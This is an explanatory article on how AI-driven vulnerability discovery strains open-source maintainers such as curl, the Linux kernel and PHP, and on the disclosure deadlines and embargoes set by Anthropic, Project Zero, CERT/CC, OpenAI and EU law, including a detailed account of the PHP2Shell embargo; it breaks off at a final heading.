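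A flaw that Anthropic's scanner found in September shows the risk of a pause. Curl had published no high-severity vulnerabilities between October 2023 and May 2026, but it rated this one high because a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on the victim's machine. The team confirmed the report within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. If the report had arrived on 1 July, it would have waited a month. The discovery also weakens Stenberg's conclusion in May that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he only presumed that an Anthropic model had found the flaw.

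Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept only high and critical ones private. Anyone can now help assess a public report, improve a fix or check an advisory. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes to share the work among more people. Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them somewhat longer to use a flaw before the fixed version comes out. He accepts this because low- and medium-severity flaws do limited harm.

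He considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, and if curl refused to assign a CVE number to a genuine vulnerability, someone else would assign one. The project has instead raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. This probably lowered the share of the November findings that curl confirmed, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

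### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's figures seem to show that capacity isn't fixed. In August, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, published a chart of CVEs per release. The number averaged about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, then passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2. The next version could pass 2,000 if the trend continues, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

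Kroah-Hartman confirmed that these are flaws developers fixed during each cycle, according to the Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). The kernel's developers deliberately err on the side of caution when they assign CVE numbers, so many of the flaws may pose little danger. Even so, they fixed about three times as many per release as before. One likely reason is that kernel contributors usually send patches, so the person who finds a flaw often does part of the repair.

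The patches still need reviewers. Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the networking code, wrote in August that his team was "completely overwhelmed". He was describing the number of patches, although the headline in Tom's Hardware connects the remark to CVEs. He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches his team had handled in that cycle were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications prompted by AI. In the same message he thanked Meta for paying for several AI models to review each patch, which eliminates some of the hallucinations.

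In November Lorenzo Stoakes, a leading reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code, stepped back from that work. The Tom's Hardware article *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". He estimated that poor AI-generated patches made up half or more of what he saw. His complaint was about these patches, so it isn't evidence about vulnerability reports. Stoakes had earlier argued that language models differ from older programming tools because they let someone with little or no knowledge produce and send a complete patch.

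The kernel's reviewers therefore still have the problem that curl largely no longer has. They can reduce it by using software to reject obvious mistakes or by giving priority to contributors with a good record. Neither would have helped curl much in 2026, when most reports described something real. The kernel's load may also change quickly. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who leads the project, wondered in November whether the flood of patches had peaked.

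### Who should do the work, and who should pay

The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures wanted more time to design patches. A slower pace lets them keep up, but while Anthropic holds a finding, the flaw remains in the code, where an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

Another answer is that people who find flaws with AI should do more of the repair, as Stenberg argues in a guide for people who report flaws. An almost unlimited number of people can search curl for flaws, but a few overloaded maintainers have to handle all the reports. He asks finders for a reproducer and a patch, and says even a patch that gets only 80% of the way is useful. This is less work than it used to be, since reproducers were once hard to build and an AI model can now make one in a prompt or two.

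Curl's experience with the security company Aisle supports his view. Over about a year, Aisle's engineers used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 published curl CVEs, more than any other group or person has found. They also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg describes the cooperation as entirely positive and credits the accuracy of the findings and the skilled people behind them.

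A patch from a finder who doesn't understand the code can have the opposite effect, as the kernel's reviewers discovered. Several of the findings in Anthropic's November batch came with patches. Some were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the problem and write the fix. Requiring a patch with every report would also turn away people who can recognise a flaw but can't fix it, and the flaws they didn't report would leave users exposed. Maintainers can avoid this by asking for patches without requiring them, though they are then left with the hardest cases.

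Finders and the companies that depend on the software could pay instead. Salaries for maintainers add triage capacity, while bounties reward finding flaws, which now needs little encouragement. PHP's security team already includes developers paid by the PHP Foundation, and Daubois asks businesses that rely on the language to sponsor more. Stenberg wants companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers.

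Much of the help from AI companies has come as access to models or as more scanning. Besides OpenAI's support for PHP and Meta's for the kernel, Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process and triage reports. Anthropic did not name a sum in its May announcement. Help from AI companies can also add to maintainers' work. In June a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits finished a week-long review of curl in cooperation with OpenAI, which produced a list of 22 issues. A week later, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*.

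Funding also takes time to help, because a new developer has to learn the code before judging reports about it. When Stenberg appealed for funding in May, he wrote that it was already a little late for short-term help. He also envied projects that had shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then received enough money to hire several full-time engineers. Curl's record gives its commercial users less reason to worry, and they can use the program without paying.

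The July pause was a small test of whether commercial users would pay for protection. Any company could have kept its access to the security team by buying a support contract, and Stenberg reports that no new customers signed up. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried. But some may not have heard about the pause, and a large company would have struggled to get a contract approved in the roughly two weeks between the announcement and 1 July.

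## How long a flaw should stay secret

Many professional finders set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they publish the flaw whether or not anyone has fixed it. They don't need the maintainer's agreement to set the deadline, so a maintainer who falls behind may see a flaw become public before the fix is ready.

A finder can also publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure. The maintainer then learns of the flaw when attackers do. Curl has chosen something close to this for minor flaws, which it now handles in public. Alternatively, a finder can stay silent until the maintainer is ready, however long that takes. An embargo is an agreement among several parties, such as a maintainer and the distributors who package the program, to keep a flaw and its fix secret until a set time.

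The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of flaws between the people who find them and software companies. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing*, any agreement to keep a flaw secret depends on people outside it, because anyone else who finds the flaw can publish or exploit it. A disclosure deadline has the same weakness, since someone else may find the flaw before the deadline passes.

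### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic allows 90 days before disclosure for flaws it reports before the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027 it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If a fix comes out first, Anthropic currently waits 45 days after the fix before it publishes full technical details, and will wait 30 days from January. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found the old policy contradictory because it also promised to share details once a patch was out. Anthropic probably means it may announce the flaw immediately but withhold the instructions for exploiting it.

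Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. Maintainers have rated far fewer flaws high or critical than Claude has, so many reports that start with 30 days may end up with 45.

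The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. This exception could be large, because Anthropic has sent most of its reports without an independent check, though its own staff may have reviewed some of them.

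Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, changed its rules three days before Anthropic did. It used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, wait another 30 days after the fix before publishing the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. If a vendor releases a fix on day 85, its users have five days to install it before the details appear, instead of 30. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

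CERT/CC's policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, though it negotiates other dates when it has to. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI sets no deadline and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond.

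| Finder | Deadline now | Announced change | Wait after a fix | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 or 45 days from 1 January 2027 | 45 days for full details, 30 from January | 7 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | None beyond the deadline | 7 days |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | No fixed wait | Earlier, case by case |
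| OpenAI | None | None | No fixed wait | May publish without consent |

The seven-day limit comes from a policy that covers all of Google. Every day that an exploited flaw stays secret and unpatched, attackers can break into more devices. Google concedes that some vendors can't update a product in a week, but says a week should be enough to publish advice, such as to switch off the affected service temporarily. Project Zero has sometimes relaxed this limit. In 2020, it extended the deadline for four exploited flaws to between 23 and 101 days.

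### How 90 days became the norm

CERT/CC has used a 45-day disclosure deadline since October 2000, when Hernan (2000) announced it on a security mailing list in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Its staff thought a large organisation would find this hard to meet and saw little to gain from a shorter deadline. They also argued that without predictable publication, frustrated researchers would publish flaws themselves to force vendors to act.

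For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to disclose a flaw. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), so the team adopted a 90-day deadline. When Google (2015) extended the deadline to the whole company, it called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice and considered it suitable for the industry at the time. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90 and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, 120. Google did not base the deadline on any estimate of how soon an attacker would find the same flaw.

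Project Zero caused controversy by publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had failed to fix in time. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that the team then added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled. In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 regardless of when the fix came out, and in 2021 it added the 30-day wait after a fix. It intended to shorten both periods gradually, and Security Affairs' *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* mentions a plan for 84 and 28 days in 2022. The 90-day deadline remained until AI models changed the team's reasoning.

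### The argument for shorter deadlines

Anthropic and Project Zero now make similar arguments. Other people will probably find the same flaw soon, and some of them will be attackers. Secrecy can't protect users from an attacker who already knows about the flaw. A deadline makes maintainers release fixes sooner, so a shorter deadline should leave attackers less time to exploit the flaw.

Older estimates of how often people find the same flaw vary widely. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that two or more parties independently discovered 15 to 20% of them within a year. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for unknown flaws and estimated that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Part of the gap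 arises because *Taking Stock* looked for duplicates among reported flaws, while the RAND collection held flaws whose owners had kept them for use.

Nobody has published a comparable rate for 2026. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. In one case, according to Garrity, Aisle found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two firms independently finding the same critical flaw in PHP. Some maintainers had also fixed flaws found by Anthropic before its reports arrived. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger doesn't show who found each flaw first or how long the second discovery took.

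The rate at which different people find the same flaw has probably risen. Thousands of people can now use the same few models to search the same popular programs, and their results will overlap more than those of specialists who each had their own methods. The rate probably also changes over time. Someone searching with an unreleased model has few rivals, but gains many the day a similar model goes on sale.

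There is less evidence about how often attackers find the same flaws, because they don't report them. Project Zero says attackers find or buy the same flaws often enough to affect its policy, but that it can't tell whether they had found any particular one. Attackers have access to similar tools, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they probably find some of the same flaws in the popular programs both sides search, but that access doesn't show how often this happens.

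Project Zero has the best evidence that deadlines speed up fixes. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the team's reports. There is no comparison group, so vendors may have improved for other reasons. Some had also prioritized Project Zero's reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from fixing other flaws later.

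The 95.5% also depends on the grace period. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted from February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629, or 85%, within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period. Project Zero abolished the grace period in November, so unless vendors speed up, about one in eight of the flaws that would previously have counted as fixed on time will become public shortly before they are fixed.

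These results come mostly from companies with paid security staff. Anthropic's reports to open-source projects have gone much worse, and most of the early ones had no known fix after 90 days. But those reports don't show that deadlines fail with volunteers, because Anthropic often didn't enforce its own, which gave maintainers little reason to fear them. About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity counted ten findings past the deadline and still unpublished, with 168 more due within a month. In November Anthropic still had serious reports overdue for publication, and gave those maintainers another 30 days.

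### What a rediscovery rate implies

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else finds a given flaw. The chance that nobody has found it after three months is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so by the end of a 90-day deadline other people will have found about 14% of such flaws. If the monthly chance is 20%, they will have found about 49%.

The 5% and 20% rates are hypothetical. The yearly estimate by Herr and colleagues implies a rate of roughly 1.5% a month.

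| Time in secret | At 1.5% a month | At 5% a month | At 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 45 days | 2% | 7% | 28% |
| 60 days | 3% | 10% | 36% |
| 90 days | 4% | 14% | 49% |

Cutting the secret period from 90 days to 30 prevents about three rediscoveries per hundred flaws at the old rediscovery rate, and 29 at a rate of 20% a month. If rediscovery has become that common, a deadline that was reasonable in 2015 is now much too long.

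The danger from a flaw ends when users have a fix or some other protection, but the calculation assumes it ends when the secrecy does. If a maintainer needs 80 days whatever the deadline, a 30-day limit still leaves attackers 80 days to use the flaw, and for the last 50 any attacker can read about it. A high rediscovery rate is a reason to fix flaws faster, but it justifies earlier publication only if the deadline speeds up the fix or if operators can use the details to protect themselves before the fix arrives.

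The rates also include rediscoveries by people who aren't attackers. If one rediscovery in ten is by an attacker, a 20% monthly rate becomes 2% for attackers, who will have found about 6% of flaws after three months. The chance of rediscovery also varies from month to month. Herr and colleagues found that rediscovery of Android flaws reached 20% within 90 days but only just over 21% within 120. Some flaws are easy to find, so several people find them quickly, while others may stay hidden for years. A shorter deadline helps most with the easy ones, but a finder can't always tell which those are.

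A larger omission is the time before the report, when a finding can wait months for review. The disclosure deadline starts only when the maintainer hears of the flaw, so cutting 60 days from it does not shorten that wait. Garrity estimated that at the pace of its first 60 days or so, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the findings it had in May, although many would fail review and never reach a maintainer.

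### The argument for more time

The opposing argument is that maintainers have limited capacity, and a shorter deadline doesn't reduce the work each report requires. A team that can handle eight reports a week and receives a hundred at once could get through all of them within a 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, it could get through only about 34, and the finder would publish the other 66 flaws unfixed.

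Anthropic's answer is to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch to one project. This protects the maintainers, but the deadline doesn't cover the time a flaw waits to be reported. If Anthropic sent those hundred reports at eight a week, the last would go out after 12 weeks. With the 30-day deadline added, that flaw could stay secret for 114 days, longer than if Anthropic had sent everything on the first day with a 90-day limit. Pacing is probably still better for users than publishing 66 unfixed flaws, provided Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first.

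Large vendors have the money to hire staff, automate testing and release updates more often, and Project Zero designed its schedule to make them do so. Silvanovich consulted the vendors that receive most of the team's reports, and they objected to an immediate cut in the deadline. They expected it to expose users while they were still improving their processes. They also warned that staff would put bugs with a deadline ahead of more serious ones, and that some vendors might decide the deadline was impossible and stop trying. Project Zero therefore shortened the deadline in steps. Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks' notice, and many of those maintainers have far fewer resources than Project Zero's vendors.

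Teams can often patch a flaw quickly, but some repairs involve too many parties to finish in a month. OpenAI and its partners spent two months responding to the PHP flaws. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in internet standards.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend in AI. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it said that better models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, and that maintainers might need more time and closer help to fix them, so it left its disclosure timetable open. OpenAI wrote this in June 2025, before the models of 2026 made rediscovery a more pressing concern. By October 2026 it was asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long flaws should stay secret, according to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage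 response* (2026).

The other premise is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero long argued that it didn't help them much. Its reports usually described one part of an attack that needed several, and it reasoned that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw anyway. Few flaws were still unfixed at the deadline, and most of those were patched soon after.

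AI has undermined this defence. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed Windows flaw, so a detailed report may now be enough for people who could never have built the rest of an exploit themselves. Silvanovich's reason for ending the 30-day wait is that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. If so, a published report on an unpatched flaw should help them at least as much. If a shorter deadline means that more flaws are still unpatched when it expires, these cases will no longer be rare.

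Even a hint about an undisclosed flaw may now be risky. Willis (2025) introduced a Project Zero trial in which the team announced which product was affected within about a week of reporting each flaw. The team considered this too vague to help an attacker, since all complex software has flaws. CERT/CC advises against hints, because a skilled person who knows that a particular feature has a flaw can often find the flaw. Naming a product gives away less than naming a feature, but an AI model can search a whole product cheaply.

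The case for publishing a flaw's details as soon as a patch is released is stronger than the case for publishing them earlier. Capable attackers can study a public patch, so further silence mainly keeps operators from learning how urgent the update is. Publishing an unfixed flaw may alert attackers who didn't know about it. A short deadline therefore suits a vendor that can reliably meet it. For an overloaded volunteer project, a pace the maintainers can sustain, with the most serious reports first, will probably protect users better.

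### Deadlines set by law

Finders choose their own deadlines, but manufacturers also face legal ones. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, entered into force in December 2024. Its reporting duties start 21 months later, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, and the Act sets the date as 11 September 2026. Most of its other requirements apply from December 2027.

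Article 14 of the Act requires a manufacturer to report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, the manufacturer must send an early warning that lists the EU countries where it knows the product is on sale. Within 72 hours of learning of it, the manufacturer must describe in general terms the product, the flaw and the exploit, along with any measures it has taken or users can take. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. The same 24- and 72-hour limits apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, but the final report is due within a month after the second notification.

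The manufacturer uses a single online platform to send each report simultaneously to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national incident response team. That team coordinates the reports and is normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. Reporting a flaw this way does not make it public, and the national team can delay passing the information to other countries if spreading it would be dangerous. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

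The reporting duty depends on reliable evidence of an attack. A company that learns of 500 serious flaws from an AI scan does not have to report them under Article 14 if there is no sign that anyone has exploited them. The Act therefore does little to settle whether an ordinary flaw should stay secret for 30 or 90 days. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone is exploiting it.

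The EU Act treats companies that build open-source code into their products as manufacturers, but not the volunteers who publish that code without selling it. From December 2027 those companies must have a coordinated disclosure policy. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must also report it to the maintainer and share any fix they have written. Maintainers will then receive even more reports, though some will include a fix.

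## Keeping a fix secret until everyone can install it

An embargo keeps a flaw and its fix secret while distributors and others prepare the fix for their users. A finder can set a disclosure deadline alone, but an embargo lasts only as long as everyone who knows the secret keeps it.

These agreements depend mostly on trust. Many open-source projects handle security reports in private advisories on GitHub, but *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026) warns that an advisory has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date. The maintainer and the person who reported the flaw have to agree on the timing themselves.

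### Who needs the fix early

The PHP project publishes source code, which somebody has to build into a working program before a server can run it. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports an interview with Dusch, a security engineer who worked on PHP's fixes in October 2026. A fix goes to distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, and into the official PHP image on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. Other people then include it in the images they build from the official one. Large hosting companies have to update their customers' servers. Firewall vendors such as Cloudflare need time to write rules that block the attack and protect sites whose owners are slow to patch. If PHP released a fix without warning, attackers could study it while all these groups were still preparing.

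Each party that joins an embargo protects its own users but adds another possible leak. Suppose every party has a 1% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten parties and about 63% with a hundred. Embargoes can be that large. Close to 100 vendors were preparing PHP's October fix, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member cited in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

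The benefit of telling more parties early shrinks as the list grows. A few distributors and hosts reach a large share of servers, while the hundredth vendor may reach very few and could leak the fix just as easily. Telling the largest parties first and the rest only in the final days before release can limit the risk, but it leaves the smaller ones less time to test.

### Two years without a fix

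Security researchers gave the name PHP2Shell to two related flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. Both were mistakes in how PHP manages memory and handles errors. Under the right conditions, either one let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. By some estimates, more than 70% of all websites use PHP.

In 2024, the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's code. It was PHP's first outside audit in years, and the budget covered only part of the code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported, a PHP developer noticed what later became the first of the two flaws. The team could imagine an attack but found no practical way to carry one out, and it had other problems to fix whose impact was clear.

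Each repair the team drafted had a serious drawback. One would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and another would have required changes to many extensions written by outside developers. The security team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making process and lack of resources. The team now allows majority decisions.

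Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that PHP officials took no action in 2024, but the Foundation's account describes repeated attempts at a repair that never led to a release. Either way, users did not get a fix. No disclosure deadline applied, because a PHP developer had noticed the problem and no outside finder was waiting to publish it. The team could postpone the decision as long as nobody else found the flaw.

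### Ten weeks in secret

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. Soon afterwards, Calif emailed Dusch to ask for an urgent meeting and showed the PHP team a small working exploit. Calif submitted its formal report on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit the mistake on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

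The fix became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. The same faulty pattern could appear in many places in PHP's code, and Dusch explained that missing even one would have meant another emergency release. Three developers did most of the work, eventually working nights and weekends. They could drop everything else because the Foundation paid them full time.

To prepare the release, the PHP team worked with distributors and firewall vendors and helped arrange fixes for some old versions that the project no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts where the team knew nobody.

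The team planned to release the fix on 22 October, 72 days after the first reports. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, before OpenAI had reported its last set of attacks. The long wait was still risky because two groups had reported the same mistake on the same day in August.

### The last day of the embargo

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate on forums and social media, along with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of PHP's own 9.2. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that no technical details had leaked by then.

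Several people leaked the news, including a Hacker News user who wanted to warn others that an important update was coming. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user did not know about any embargo and later apologised.

The Foundation brought its public announcement forward and moved the release from 22 to 21 October. It did not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to update.

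At around 20:00 UTC, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working against several targets, which revealed more about the flaws. Calif deleted the video, but copies had already spread, and the Foundation believes they sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. The Foundation checked several supposed exploits that evening and found none that worked. Dusch later said that some of the screenshots on social media showed attacks that worked on a specially modified copy of PHP but not on the standard version.

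Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software images, published images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October. The other distributors held theirs until the coordinated release at 14:00, more than six hours later.

### The dispute over Chainguard

The Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo on its own. Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its users could update at disclosure. The Foundation argued that by publishing early, Chainguard let any attacker study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. It said this "disregarded weeks of work by many parties toward a coordinated disclosure."

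In a LinkedIn response, Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, praised PHP's maintainers and apologised for adding to their stress, but defended his decision. In his account, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw itself with a basic request to a leading AI model to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details the next day and helped to test the fixes.

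Lorenc gave three reasons for releasing early: Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, much about the fix was already public, and several security vendors in the group had confirmed attacks by Tuesday night. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of exploitation. He also pointed out that anyone, not just its customers, could download Chainguard's fixed builds.

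Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that the vendors had reported only that people were probing servers and trying to exploit the flaws. "There were no confirmed exploits," he wrote. He added that the group had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information came in, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Both statements could be true if Lorenc told other vendors but not PHP's maintainers. Barnes notes that neither man says exactly who was told or when.

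Amazon runs a system called MadPot, which lures attackers to fake targets so that its staff can study their methods. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to use the PHP flaws before almost anyone was supposed to know about them. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked. According to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026), several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. One was OffSeq, whose decoy servers recorded a request resembling an exploit two hours after Calif's video, according to its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

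| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October, night | Chainguard finds the flaw after a hint |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers begin to circulate |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes its video by mistake |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys record an attempt |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed images |
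| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

These records support part of Lorenc's case. Somebody was trying to use the flaws days before the release, so the secret was no longer safe. But a request sent to a decoy does not show that the same request would have worked on a real server, and OffSeq's decoys could not be broken into. The records therefore also fit Adermann's description of people trying to exploit the flaws. News reports of Amazon's finding appeared on 22 October, after Chainguard had acted, and it is unclear whether Lorenc knew of the finding when he decided.

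Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence of exploitation. Barnes, who opposes Chainguard's position, argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, none could survive, because somebody is always probing. That is true of ordinary scanning, but an attempt aimed at an undisclosed flaw is more alarming because it suggests that the sender already knows something about the flaw. Still, the false exploits that circulated on 20 October show how easily a group under pressure could act on a mistaken report.

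Chainguard's overnight discovery is good evidence that secrecy was becoming less effective. To find the flaw, a skilled team needed to know only which software was affected and that the problem was serious. Anyone who followed security news had the same information after 15:00 on 20 October. Attackers with a capable model could have repeated Chainguard's search that evening, whatever Chainguard did the next morning.

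Even so, these arguments are a better case for ending the embargo for everyone than for letting one company leave it. A website that used Debian's or Red Hat's version of PHP could not easily switch to a Chainguard image at short notice, so most users got no protection from the early release and may have faced more danger. It is uncertain how much more, but the exposure lasted about six hours, and no published account shows that an attacker used Chainguard's images to build an exploit. The other vendors still had good reason to object, because they had kept their own users waiting on the understanding that everyone else would do the same.

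### What happened to the servers

On the evening of the release, Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote that the process had been a model of cooperation in some ways but "broke down" at the point of release. Nine days later, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that the embargo "largely held". Krazit was judging whether the parties released together, which they did not. Whittaker was looking mainly at the damage, and the mass break-ins that he and others had expected had not happened.

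Whittaker thinks the embargo probably prevented some break-ins, but also that everyone got lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Lorenc's claim that Chainguard needed little effort seems to conflict with this, but Chainguard had expert staff and a leading model, and it received the full details within a day. Firewall rules and many operators' decision to switch off their sites may also have reduced the damage. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors helped.

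Nobody has published a reliable count of the sites that went offline. Scribner's *Black October* (2026) reports that dozens of websites in the US, the UK and elsewhere went offline briefly while their operators installed the fix. Greig puts the number in the hundreds. Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An embargo can do little for these operators, because they start preparing only when the news becomes public.

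There is no good count of patched servers either. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. About 758,000 of them, or 15%, reported a version that the PHP project no longer supported. Only 85,000, less than 2%, were running the newest releases available before the emergency fix. These figures describe servers just before the fix was released, so they don't show how many operators patched afterwards. Version numbers can also be misleading, because distributors often add a fix to an older version without changing its main number.

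Researchers at Cisco's security group Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. Greig explains that the PHP project's own fixes covered only versions from 8.2 onwards. Some users of older versions could get fixes that were arranged separately, but they had to know these existed.

Attempted attacks rose quickly and had reached the millions by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). A single attacker can send thousands of automated requests, so this figure does not show how many victims there were. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a sharp rise in attempts but only "limited success".

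Some attacks did succeed. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the exploits against targets in four countries. The attacks compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. Twenty-four is a minimum because it counts only the break-ins that investigators had found in one campaign. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* is consistent with this report. On 4 November, two weeks after the release, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that servers were still being attacked.

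OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates are consistent with this, since the August reports came more than two months before the first recorded attempt. Whittaker suspects that the early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws on their own. Theft would favor telling fewer parties, while independent discovery would favor a shorter embargo.

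PHP handled a third, related flaw differently. On 23 October the project published a warning and advised operators to switch off one optional feature until the next routine release. The Foundation said the flaw required "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). Operators who had followed the advice from two days earlier had already switched the feature off. There is less reason to keep a flaw secret when it is hard to exploit and users can protect themselves with a simple mitigation before a fix is ready.

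### A second test in November

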